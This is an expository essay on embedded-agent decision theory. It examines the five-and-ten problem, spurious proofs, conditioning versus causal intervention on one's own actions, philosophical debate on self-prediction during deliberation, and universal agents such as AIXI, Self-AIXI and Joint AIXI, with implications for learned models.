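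An article in Inference explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. If the axioms of arithmetic are sound, anything they prove is true, so "if P is provable, then P" is true for every sentence P. Yet the axioms prove this statement only when they also prove P. In the five-and-ten problem, the statement is provable because the agent's program responds to a proof of P by acting in a way that makes P true.

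Everything the agent has proved is true. It can also prove that if it takes the ten, it gets $10, and both statements about the ten are true because it doesn't take the ten. The agent mistakenly reads P as information about what it would get by taking the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious and point out that the agent can't correct its mistake by learning or thinking more.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, writes the argument out in symbols and expresses doubt that it is valid. The argument seems valid to me, as long as the program searches for long enough. Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a version for systems with limited memory and processing speed, so being a finite computer is not enough to protect the agent.

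The program above is biased, because it takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten when it doesn't. A fairer program would look for any proofs about what the two actions pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. In this simple world, it would take the ten, because it is easy to prove that ten pays ten. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world is harder to predict. If we replace the world with a more complicated program that still pays five for the five and ten for the ten, the shortest proof may be spurious.

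The essay argues that even choosing the larger of two bills requires some way to work out what an action would do, and that knowing one's own behaviour can interfere with this. It doesn't warn that intelligent machines will often be paralysed by knowing their own actions. Learned policies don't usually choose actions by searching for proofs about their own code.

### When the probability is tiny or zero

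An agent that uses probabilities can make the same mistake without Löb's theorem, as in the earlier cosmic-ray example, where an agent expects to be broken if it ever turns right.

Suppose the agent nearly always takes the five, and can imagine only two ways in which it might take the ten. Either it takes the ten normally and gets $10, which has probability n, or its hardware has failed and it ends up with nothing, which has probability b. Then

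E(U | A = 10) = 10 × n / (n + b)

This is below $5 whenever b is greater than n. If n is one in a billion and b is three in a billion, the agent values the ten at $2.50 and keeps taking the five. Swapping the two numbers would raise that value to $7.50 and reverse the choice, but would barely change the agent's forecasts of what will happen. So an agent can predict its own actions extremely well and still badly misjudge the value of the action it doesn't take.

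If the agent is certain to take the five, n and b are both zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues fill such gaps with a limit. They take a sequence of models that all give every action some probability, let the sequence approach the agent's actual model, and use the value that the conditional probability approaches. The trouble is that different sequences can give different answers:

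| Normal choice, n | Hardware failure, b | Value of the ten as ε shrinks to zero |
|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | $10 |
| ε² | ε | $0 |

Both sequences end with the same agent, which is certain to take the five dollars. In discussing the smoking lesion problem, some defenders of conditioning doubted that it matters which kind of randomness one adds before shrinking it to zero. This example shows that the choice can make a difference as large as the whole prize.

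If a developer asks a trained network what would follow an action the network has never taken, it will return probabilities rather than a division-by-zero error. Its training on its own behaviour included no examples of that action, so the probabilities depend on how the network happens to generalise. For learned policies, the risk is a confident wrong answer, which is harder to notice than an error message.

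### What each treatment says about the ten

An agent that treats its action as an intervention has no difficulty with probability zero. Setting do(A = 10) cuts the link from the agent's program to its action but not the link from the action to the payoff, so

P(U = 10 | do(A = 10)) = 1

however unlikely the agent is to take the ten. The causal graph contains a rule for what each action pays, so the agent doesn't have to calculate the answer from how often it takes the action.

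However, someone has to supply that graph, and it has to include the agent. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the right answer looks easy from outside because we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world can't observe how its payoff depends on its action. If it has only ever taken the five, its records fit both a world where the ten pays $10 and one where it pays nothing. If it also knows its own program, and that program takes the five, then taking the ten logically contradicts what it knows, so the graph has to leave out some of that knowledge.

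Dawid's regime indicator, a non-random label for how an action comes about, also avoids dividing by the probability of an action. The agent compares P(U | F = 5) with P(U | F = 10), and neither F = 5 nor F = 10 has a probability. But all the agent's data come from the regime in which it follows its usual policy, which always takes the five. Stability would let the agent use those data to estimate P(U | F = 5), but it has no data on taking the ten from which to estimate P(U | F = 10).

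Conditioning works only if every action has positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues use the term "grain of uncertainty" for the condition that the agent's model gives positive probability to every possible history and next action. The agent can easily satisfy this condition by including, among its hypotheses, a world in which everything happens at random.

That hypothesis guarantees an answer, but not a good one. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it is in a world where it always takes the five and gets $5. It gives a small probability to one other world, in which its actions are random and the payoff is equally likely to be $0, $5 or $10. If it conditions on taking the ten, it becomes certain that it is in the random world and expects (0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = $5. Taking the ten then has the same expected payoff as taking the five, so the agent has no reason to switch.

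### Does deliberation rule out prediction?

The indicator and the grain of uncertainty imply opposite answers to the old philosophical question of whether an agent may assign probabilities to the actions it is choosing between. Rabinowicz distinguishes two negative answers in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002). The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the strong thesis.

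Spohn's first argument, from 1977, assumes that a probability is a betting rate, the ratio of the price one would pay for a bet to the prize. In the choice between the two bills, suppose you are about to take the ten when someone offers you a bet that you'll take the five. If the bet costs $10 and pays $16, you should accept it and take the five, because you end up with $11 instead of $10. If it costs $5 and pays $8, you should refuse, because you would end up with only $8. The ratio is 0.625 both times. Your willingness to bet depends on how much you would gain, not on how likely you think the action is.

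Rabinowicz replies that this works only if you are sure you'll take the five once you have placed the bet. That means being certain of your own rationality, which the weak thesis rules out. Rabinowicz accepts a repaired version of the argument, but concludes instead that bets are a bad way to measure an action's probability if offering the bet changes that probability, which may still exist.

This reply looks even stronger for a learned policy. A language model outputs probabilities for what it will write next, so no bet is needed to elicit them.

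Levi's argument starts with an agent that prefers the ten dollars and can bet on its own choice. It should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize for a bet that it will take the ten, because it can make sure it wins by taking the ten. So its betting rate is 1. If that rate is its probability, the agent is certain that it will take the ten, and the five is no longer an option. The same reasoning applies to every decision, so a rational agent's only options would be the ones it ought to choose, and a theory of rational choice could never rule out an option.

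Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds that an agent could assign probabilities to its options without contradicting itself, but they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" that plays no part in working out what its options are worth. Spohn's second argument is similar. He argues that people choose the act they like best, whatever its probability, so there is no reason to say that they have such probabilities.

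Rabinowicz suggests two uses for an agent's predictions about its own choice. A deliberating agent can spend less time on options that it probably won't choose. And in problems like Death in Damascus, the agent's growing confidence that it will go to one city makes the other city look safer. The first use seems risky in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that has always taken the five will consider itself unlikely to take the ten, give that option little thought, and go on taking the five.

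Alan Hájek argues against the thesis in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). Before you start deliberating, you may have a good estimate of what you'll do. According to the strong thesis, that estimate disappears when you begin and a new one appears when you finish, without your receiving any evidence. Hájek also finds it odd that onlookers may forecast your choice but you may not, even though you usually know more about yourself than they do.

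Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are ordinary and harmless. For example, an airport's flip-tile arrivals board shows no arrival time while it is updating. Their fictional detective Marple was 75% sure at breakfast that the butler did it, found new evidence at lunch, and is now reconsidering as she paces the garden. Reporting that she is 75% sure would be misleading. Liu and Price accept the possible reply that the old figure is still in her memory, and they regard the disagreement as partly about whether to call that figure a credence.

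For a machine, this part of the dispute seems mostly verbal. Engineers can sometimes forecast a model's decision from its activations and record how the forecast changes as the model reasons. The important question is whether the part of the system that chooses should use that forecast. The philosopher Katia Vavova describes the thesis in these terms, as the view that it isn't rational for a deliberating agent to consider evidence about what it is likely to do.

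*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses an extreme case to distinguish predicting an action from deciding to do it. Neuroscientists have put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts, and they tell you they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them and predict that you'll go. Your prediction is based on evidence about what will happen, whereas a decision to walk would be based on your reasons for walking.

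The philosopher James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, disagrees with Levi in holding that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to being an agent. But he comes close to Levi's view in holding that these beliefs play no part in justifying the choice. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) likewise shows that the formula for causal expected utility doesn't include the probabilities of acts.

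Evidential theory doesn't require an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts either. Rabinowicz points out that its formula uses only the probabilities of outcomes given acts, and an agent could have these without the act probabilities. Such an agent wouldn't divide by zero, because it would start with the conditional probabilities instead of calculating them. The difficulty, again, is explaining where it would get them.

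### Spohn's thesis and Dawid's indicator

Because F has no probability, Dawid's indicator can look like Spohn's thesis in statistical notation. Both descend from Leonard Savage's theory, which gives acts no probability. Huttegger explains that Richard Jeffrey's evidential theory dropped this restriction. Levi concludes that the only theories compatible with the ban on predicting one's own choice are those that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. P(outcome | F = action) has this form.

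But an agent can still predict its own action in Dawid's notation. In the idle regime, where nobody interferes, the action is an ordinary random variable, so the agent can be certain that it will take the five if it follows its usual policy, P(A = 5 | F = idle) = 1, and still ask how much it would get under F = 10. This is closer to a suggestion that Rabinowicz makes on behalf of the thesis's defenders, that one part of the mind forecasts actions while another chooses without consulting the forecast. Using the indicator therefore preserves Levi's claim that the forecast is no use in choosing, but not the stronger claim that a deliberating agent has no forecast.

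Leaving F without a probability also has a cost, which an embedded agent will feel more than a statistician does. If an event E depends on the act, a probability for E implies one for the act:

P(act) = [P(E) − P(E | no act)] / [P(E | act) − P(E | no act)]

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, an agent that thinks the opaque box has a 70% chance of being full must give a probability of (0.70 − 0.01) / 0.98, or about 0.70, to taking one box. If it refuses to forecast its own choice, it can't say how likely the box is to be full either. In Hájek's example, your partner will worry if and only if you go to Iraq, so you likewise can't say how likely your partner is to worry until you have stopped deliberating about the trip.

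Levi accepts this and concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. That seems a serious limitation for an agent whose actions affect much of what it has to predict. The agent could keep a separate forecast for each action, which is how the indicator works, but it would have to do this for everything its choice might influence or reveal.

The restriction applies only to the present choice. Levi allows an agent to predict its own later choices just as it would predict anyone else's, so the agent can still plan several steps ahead.

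### Exploring, randomising and ruling nothing out

The simplest repair is to admit some uncertainty, since an agent may know its program perfectly but not the hardware that runs it. Demski and Garrabrant reply that this often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can construct the spurious proof within that 95%. Uncertainty about the hardware also leads to the cosmic-ray problem. Huttegger finds a related limit in trying to reconcile the two decision theories. In his models, they still conflict when the agent expects not to be fully effective.

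Forced exploration is more effective. If the agent takes a random action every so often, then taking the ten no longer suggests a fault. In the earlier example, suppose the agent takes the ten 1% of the time as an experiment. Then

E(U | A = 10) = 10 × 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.000000003)

which is almost exactly $10. The agent also collects real data about what the ten pays.

Exploration only works if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a separate situation and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of its next one. The agent can still know how often it takes each action, but it can never be certain which it will take next.

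The cost of exploring depends on what the agent might try. Once it has learned to take the ten, exploring the five 1% of the time costs 5 cents per choice on average. If the other option destroyed something worth $10,000, the same rate of exploration would cost $100 per choice. The agent also learns little about long plans by exploring one step at a time. At that rate, a plan that succeeds only after ten unusual actions in a row would come up by chance about once in 10²⁰ attempts. As in the security guard example, an unpredictable action can also have different results from the same action when others know the agent will take it.

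Language models already have a mild form of exploration, because they usually sample their output at random. Every possible next word then has some chance of being chosen, but often a tiny one. If the model would take the ten dollars only once in a billion choices, training may never include the result, and the model may be right to treat that choice as a glitch. Developers also often exclude the least likely words before sampling, which reduces their probability to zero.

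If the agent's prior rules nothing out, the value it assigns to taking the ten depends on which of its unlikely hypotheses best explains that action. This is the same weakness we saw in the random world. The agent gets the right answer only if it gives enough weight to worlds in which it takes the ten and nothing else is wrong.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Meulemans and colleagues consider any set of agents, in any environment, whose policies always do the same thing in the same situation. They prove that, however bad the policies are, the agents can have beliefs that make every policy the best response and that are never contradicted by what any agent observes.

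In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's policy could be to always take the five, with the matching belief that taking the five pays $5 and taking the ten would lead to disaster. The agent receives $5 as expected and never finds out what the ten pays. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic. An evidential agent may avoid the ten even without thinking the bill is dangerous, because it believes that taking the ten would show that it lives in a bad world.

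The agent's predictions may still be perfectly accurate. If it gives some weight to the true world, its forecasts of what actually happens will become correct, but this doesn't constrain its beliefs about actions it never takes.

The same proposition applies to agents that keep themselves out of their world model, so conditioning alone isn't to blame. Such an agent can have an incorrect causal graph in which taking the ten causes a disaster, and its experience won't contradict that graph any more than it would an incorrect conditional probability.

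The result also requires uncertainty about rewards. An agent that knows a $10 bill is worth $10 can't believe that it is worth nothing. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied agents that leave themselves out of the model, know their own rewards and see everything the others do. They proved that whenever such agents act on beliefs that nothing contradicts, their observable behaviour matches that of some Nash equilibrium, in which everyone responds optimally to what the others would really do. Meulemans and colleagues show that the corresponding guarantee fails for embedded agents even in this simple setting.

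Their proposition establishes only that suitable beliefs exist. It doesn't tell us that a sensible prior or ordinary training would produce them. An agent with broad beliefs also has a reason to experiment, because what it learns may be worth more than the experiment costs. Suppose it will make 100 choices and believes that the ten either always pays $10 or always costs $1,000. Trying it once will settle the matter. With q for the probability of the bad case, trying the ten is worth

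(1 − q) × $1,000 + q × (−$1,000 + 99 × $5)

while always taking the five is worth $500. The agent should try the ten if q is below about 0.33. Above that, it never tries, so q never changes, however wrong it is.

Meulemans and colleagues say that this passive exploration is often too weak to overcome a belief in catastrophe. They mention Thompson sampling, the method from the casino, as a more active alternative. An agent using it would occasionally draw the hypothesis that the ten is safe and act on it, even if q were 0.5.

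That is an improvement only if the belief is false. An agent that avoids deleting a company's backups because it expects a disaster is also acting on an untested belief, and nobody wants it to test that one. For actions like this, a developer has to supply the information through simulations or records of what happened to others. A language model has been trained on accounts of many things it has never done, including picking up ten-dollar bills, so it is unlikely to predict that picking one up would be catastrophic. But those accounts describe what happened when other people chose to act, often for reasons the text leaves out, which was also the problem with the hospital's records.

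## Universal learners that predict their own actions: AIXI and its successors

The theory of universal AI studies idealised agents that consider every hypothesis a computer could represent. Researchers can use them to examine whether an agent with broad enough beliefs would learn from experience what its own actions are evidence of. No real machine could run these agents, but they show which problems would remain even with unlimited computing power.

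### AIXI treats its actions as inputs

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI builds on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. In that theory, a sequence's prior probability is the chance that a universal computer's output begins with that sequence when its program is generated by coin flips. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple patterns get more weight.

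AIXI adds actions. In each cycle it acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) presents it as a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the next percept. AIXI starts with a weight w(ν) for each possible environment ν, and after each cycle it updates these weights:

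w(ν | h, a, e) ∝ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the agent that acts optimally in the weighted average of all these environments.

AIXI's update has no factor for the probability of its own actions, so it can't mistake them for evidence. In the prize-or-frog problem, it would correctly expect to find the prize half the time.

The drawback is that AIXI cannot model itself as part of the world. Its hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute to be approximated this way. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, its hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains another AIXI, and it may never learn to predict such a world.

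### Planning with a model that includes the planner

Everitt and colleagues asked how an agent should plan over many steps if its model does cover its own actions. The model also has a hidden state s, such as the quality of the air, that can influence both actions and percepts. They found three natural theories, which differ in how the agent predicts the next percept:

causal: P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(e | s, h, a)

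action-evidential: P(e | h, a) = Σ P(s | h, a) × P(e | s, h, a)

policy-evidential: P(e | h, π) = Σ P(s | h, π) × P(e | s, h, π)

Each sum is over the hidden states, and π is the agent's plan for the rest of its life. In all three theories, the agent calculates expected utility backwards from the last step and may only adopt plans that it will still choose to follow later.

There is only one causal theory because intervening on the whole plan gives the same forecast as intervening on the next action. The forecasts match because later interventions would provide no evidence about s.

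Even the causal agent treats its past actions as evidence, since they are part of h. Its belief about the air doesn't change while it is deciding whether to browse the internet, but once it starts browsing, it becomes more confident that the air is stale. An agent following the Bayesian control rule, Ortega and Braun's remedy for self-delusion, never makes that update. If the model's action probabilities came from an expert with hidden knowledge, Everitt and colleagues' causal agent would still become deluded, just one step later. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model describes the agent accurately.

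In their example where all three theories disagree, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents are infected. An agent can give up 4 units of utility for a guaranteed cure from a doctor. Otherwise, it always meets a kitten if it is healthy, but only 20% of the time if it is infected. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit of utility and illness subtracts 10.

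Consider an action-evidential agent that skips the doctor. It has a 40% chance of falling ill without seeing a kitten. If it sees a kitten and leaves it alone, both facts suggest good health, and its probability of infection falls to 1/21. Its expected utility is

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −4.3

which is slightly worse than paying the doctor. The results for all three are:

| Theory | Skipping the doctor | Seeing the doctor | Decision | Would it pet a kitten? |
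|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −4.4 | −4 | Sees the doctor | Yes |
| Action-evidential | −4.3 | −4 | Sees the doctor | No |
| Policy-evidential | −3.5 | −4 | Skips the doctor | No |

The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet kittens as evidence of good health before it has met one. This lowers the probability it assigns to falling ill without seeing a kitten from 0.40 to 0.32.

This last result depends on an odd detail of the calculation. An agent that meets no kitten still takes a second action, which does nothing and has a 50% chance of matching the plan. Only infected agents meet no kitten, so requiring a match counts as evidence against infection. If we remove the idle action, the value of skipping the doctor drops to −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor too.

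The formula conditions on the actions the agent actually takes, and an agent that never meets a kitten trivially complies with a plan not to pet one. Everitt and colleagues describe the theory as updating on "the kind of agent I am", but that is a fact about the policy, which a decision-rule node would express better. Conditioning on a rule of not petting kittens lowers the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.2. The expected loss from skipping the doctor is then only 2, so the agent stays at home, as Everitt and colleagues intended.

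The causal theory also has a weakness, which matters more for learned models. Everitt and colleagues show that the hidden states can always be merged into one without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and percepts. Merging them doesn't affect either evidential agent, but it turns the causal agent into an action-evidential one. The causal agent's decisions therefore depend on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and chance, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for choosing that division. A network trained only to predict sequences learns probabilities that are the same in the merged and unmerged models, so its training gives no reason to prefer either model.

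### Separate beliefs or one joint distribution

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It represents this uncertainty with one mixture over environments and another over policies. To choose an action, it looks one step ahead and assumes that its later behaviour will follow the policy mixture.

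The agent's beliefs about the environment and about itself are independent, so it learns about the environment only from percepts and about itself only from actions. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter proposed in 2025, instead uses a single distribution over both actions and percepts. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole alternating sequence and plans using the conditional probabilities.

To see the difference, suppose an agent considers two possibilities equally likely. Either the air is stale and it browses 80% of the time, or the air is fresh and it browses 20% of the time. It then finds itself browsing:

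| | Probability that it is a frequent browser | Probability that the air is stale |
|---|---|---|
| Before browsing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Self-AIXI, after browsing | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Joint AIXI, after browsing | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Self-AIXI's prior can't represent the link between the agent's habits and the air, so its beliefs about itself are correct but it learns nothing about the room. Joint AIXI gives a hypothesis more weight as a description of the environment if it assigned high probability to the agent's actions. This makes Joint AIXI a form of the action-evidential theory, as Wyeth and Hutter note.

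Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's over time, but their proof needed some rather strong assumptions. Kim and Lee show without those assumptions that Self-AIXI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance. They also propose an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It predicts from its own record the total reward that will follow each action, and it acts at random a small share of the time. AIQI too needs its hypotheses to include the truth about how its own policy performs.

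### Failing to learn that the reward copies the action

Wyeth and Hutter tested Joint AIXI's predictor on a very simple environment. The agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward, a pattern a person would notice after a few rounds.

They prove that, for some infinite sequences of actions, the predictor never settles on the rule that the reward matches the action. Its probability that the next reward will match keeps falling below some fixed level less than 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's predictor doesn't have this problem, because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which fits perfectly whatever the actions are.

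Joint AIXI's hypotheses must predict the agent's actions as well as its rewards. A hypothesis that predicts every reward correctly can still lose weight because it predicts the actions badly. No program can generate the action sequences in the proof.

The failure also depends on letting the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, which can happen because some programs stop printing. Solomonoff normalisation corrects this by dividing the probabilities by their sum at each step. The predictor's probability for the true next percept then approaches 1 in any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

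It's also unknown whether Joint AIXI would ever cause the original failure through its own actions. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, whereas Joint AIXI would choose its own and might never produce a harmful sequence. This isn't guaranteed, because its policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the theorems that normally ensure good predictions don't apply to the history it generates.

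Wyeth and Hutter briefly describe another predictor, which uses only the environment part of each joint hypothesis and updates the weights on percepts alone. They show that the probability it assigns to any sequence of percepts is at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI assigns, so it must learn the copying rule for every sequence of actions. An agent can therefore use hypotheses that cover both itself and its environment without the failure, as long as it doesn't count its own actions as evidence when it weighs those hypotheses.

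### The embedded Bayesian agent

Meulemans and colleagues keep the action as evidence and enlarge the set of hypotheses instead. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes". A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and ρ is the weighted average of all the universes. The agent updates its weights twice in each cycle, first on what it does and then on what it sees:

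w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

The first line contains the likelihood of the agent's own action, the term that *Shaking the foundations* removes.

To plan, the agent takes the environment model ρ(e | h, a) and looks for the policy π that would earn the most if the probability of a history were

Π π(a | h) × ρ(e | h, a)

Meulemans and colleagues call the solution the embedded best response. It uses π in place of the self-model ρ(a | h). The agent still learns a self-model, but doesn't need it to plan.

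Computing a best response means planning over an unlimited future. Their one-step planner is cheaper and relies on the self-model. It picks the action with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = Σ ρ(e | h, a) × [(1 − γ) × reward(e) + γ × V(h, a, e)]

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of later rewards, and V is what the agent expects to earn afterwards if it behaves as the self-model predicts.

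At first, this makes only one good choice and leaves the rest to habit. That choice becomes part of the history, so the self-model learns that the agent makes such improvements, and V starts to include them. Once the self-model has learned to predict this, a planner that looks k steps ahead is in effect looking 2k steps ahead, and its effective horizon keeps growing as the process repeats. Under further assumptions, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the planner approaches fully optimal planning. The idea comes from Self-AIXI and resembles MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which also trains its policy to predict the results of its own search.

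### A grain of truth about oneself

The agent's forecasts become accurate if its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer introduced this condition for players who try to predict each other. Here it means that the mixture gives every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability:

ρ(history) ≥ C × P_true(history), with C > 0

If the true universe is one of the agent's hypotheses and has positive weight, the agent's forecasts of both its percepts and its own actions converge to the true probabilities. Convergence is usually fast, because the total prediction error is bounded by an amount proportional to the logarithm of 1 / w(truth), where w(truth) is the true universe's starting weight. Lowering that weight from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound.

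The dogmatic beliefs from the five-and-ten problem can still persist, because they concern actions the agent never takes.

Unlike an ordinary learner, whose true environment is fixed, an embedded agent has to learn about a world that includes its own policy, which depends on its beliefs. If its hypotheses about itself don't include the policy it follows, adding that policy changes its beliefs, and so perhaps its best policy, which may again be missing. To avoid this, the set of hypotheses has to be large enough to contain the agents that reason with it.

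Ordinary programs can't do this in general, because a program could compute a forecast of its own output and then do the opposite. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano devised reflective oracles to avoid this problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions such as "does this program print 1 with probability above one half?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. If the program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the oracle answers at random. The program then prints 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

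In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents who hold beliefs over the class. They apply this to Self-AIXI and obtain a version with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A program can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close its approximation is.

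Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to agents with joint beliefs and construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Both solutions assume that all the agents use the same oracle, whose answers already make the agents' predictions of one another consistent. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency" and would like to remove the assumption of a shared oracle. The assumption seems mild for copies of one model, which share their weights, but much less so for agents from rival companies. An agent that only has to predict itself presumably doesn't need to share an oracle with others.

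They also accept that any practical version, such as a neural network, will probably lack a grain of truth. How well the method works without one is an open question.

### Are interventions only for outsiders?

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for conditioning on actions: it gives agents new ways to cooperate, and it suits today's pretrained models. Neither reason shows that conditioning gives the right answer. The first concerns its benefits when other agents are similar. The second is mainly about convenience, although the trouble with merged hidden states suggests that the inconvenience of treating actions as interventions is fundamental.

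Their theoretical argument is that an intervention is the right tool only when the agent is outside the system it models. An outsider's action disturbs the system's default behaviour, and the do-operator predicts its effects. An embedded agent's deliberation is part of how the universe unfolds, so there is no disturbance to represent. Cutting the links between the action and its causes would only discard evidence.

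This is convincing for forecasts, but less so for plans. When the agent looks for a best response, it replaces its self-model with a candidate policy and leaves the environment model alone, much as Pearl deletes the factor for treatment and keeps the others. But the candidate may differ greatly from the agent's usual behaviour, and ρ(e | h, a) may describe what happens when the agent acts habitually. The hospital agent's mistake was to use accurate predictions about its old policy to choose a new one. If there is a grain of truth, the self-model eventually converges to the policy the agent follows, and the gap closes. Until then, an embedded agent can change its default behaviour.

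### Prize-or-frog with a second hypothesis

*Shaking the foundations* reaches the opposite conclusion, that a model must treat its own actions as interventions. Hutter co-wrote both papers, so they may not flatly contradict each other.

In the original problem, the model was certain of success because the only policy it knew was that of an expert who always found the prize. An embedded Bayesian agent would consider at least two possibilities:

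- my choices track the prize (weight w)
- my choices are blind (weight 1 − w)

On both hypotheses, the agent opens each box half the time, so opening box 1 doesn't change w. It does change the agent's opinion about where the prize is. Conditioning gives

P(prize | a = 1) = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5w

With w = 0.9, the agent expects to succeed 95% of the time. If it is blind, that expectation is a delusion, though slightly milder than the original.

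The agent then looks inside the box. Finding the prize doubles the odds it assigns to the hypothesis that its choices track the prize. Finding a frog refutes that hypothesis, so w falls to zero and the agent correctly predicts 0.5 from then on. It also infers that the prize was in the other box, whereas in the original model this calculation required dividing zero by zero. A blind agent has a 50% chance of finding a frog in each round, so the delusion lasts two rounds on average.

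The agent would take longer to rule out being a fallible expert. Suppose the first hypothesis is that its choices find the prize 95% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of that hypothesis by 1.9, and each frog divides them by 10. For a blind agent, the odds are multiplied by a geometric mean of about 0.44 per round. Even if they started at 999 to 1, they would usually be even after eight or nine rounds.

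An agent that intervenes predicts 0.5 from the start, and is right if it is blind. But a learned policy may not be blind. Its network might respond to a faint croak from one of the boxes that its planning model doesn't represent. If it simply acts on the network's output, it will find the prize every time, and an agent that always intervenes will go on predicting 0.5:

| How the agent predicts its success | If it is really blind | If its choices really track the prize |
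|---|---|---|
| Conditions, with both hypotheses | Starts at 0.5 + 0.5w, correct after one frog | Approaches 1, correctly |
| Conditions, with only the tracking hypothesis | Certain of success, then undefined after a frog | Certain of success, correctly |
| Intervenes | 0.5, correctly | 0.5, too low |

The two papers disagree because they study different models. In *Shaking the foundations*, the action probabilities describe an expert, but a different system uses them to act. If that system conditions on its own action, it is in effect assuming w = 1 when w = 0. For Meulemans and colleagues, the action probabilities are the agent's beliefs about itself, which it can correct using its own record. In Dawid's terms, stability fails for the first model because it learned in one regime and acts in another, while the second learns in the regime where it acts.

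Neither prediction helps the agent choose between the boxes, because both boxes always look equally good. The difference matters if the agent has a third option, such as a sure payment worth 70% of the prize. A blind agent that conditions with w = 0.9 will open a box and lose 0.2 of a prize on average, then take the sure payment once it has seen a frog. An agent that tracks the prize but intervenes will take the payment every time and give up 0.3 of a prize per round. If a box held something fatal instead of a frog, the blind agent's one mistake would be far worse. An agent that conditions with w below 0.4 also prefers the payment, so it may never open a box and find out whether its choices track the prize.

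The agent also has to condition on the process that actually makes the choice. Suppose the agent learns that its choices track the prize, and a planner then takes over from the network. Both boxes look equally good to the planner, so it breaks the tie by always opening box 1. The agent is now blind, because its choice no longer depends on the croak, and its record comes from a policy it no longer follows. This is the same gap between habit and plan as before.

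The embedded agent's universes also leave out some causal information. They only assign probabilities to sequences of actions and percepts, so "my choices track the prize" and "the prize appears in whichever box I open" are the same hypothesis. An outsider could distinguish them by intervening to make the agent open box 1, which would contain the prize half the time in the first case and always in the second. The agent can predict its own future without that distinction, but a developer who plans to override its choices needs it.

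### When the true policy is missing

The embedded agent recovered from its delusion because "my choices are blind" was one of its hypotheses. Suppose instead that it considers only two hypotheses about itself, that it is an expert who finds the prize 90% of the time or one who finds it 70% of the time. The agent is actually blind and succeeds half the time. Over many rounds, the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the weaker expert by about 1.5 per round, so the agent becomes practically certain that it is that expert. It then predicts a 70% success rate forever, although its record shows 50%.

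The intervening agent predicts 0.5 here without any hypothesis about its own policy. It needs to know that its choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, and that opening a box doesn't move the prize. Conditioning therefore relies on the true policy being among the agent's hypotheses, while intervening relies on a correct causal graph. Joint AIXI is the extreme case of an agent whose hypotheses leave out its true policy, since they include every computable environment but not the policy itself. Nobody can currently guarantee that it would learn to expect a reward that copies its action.

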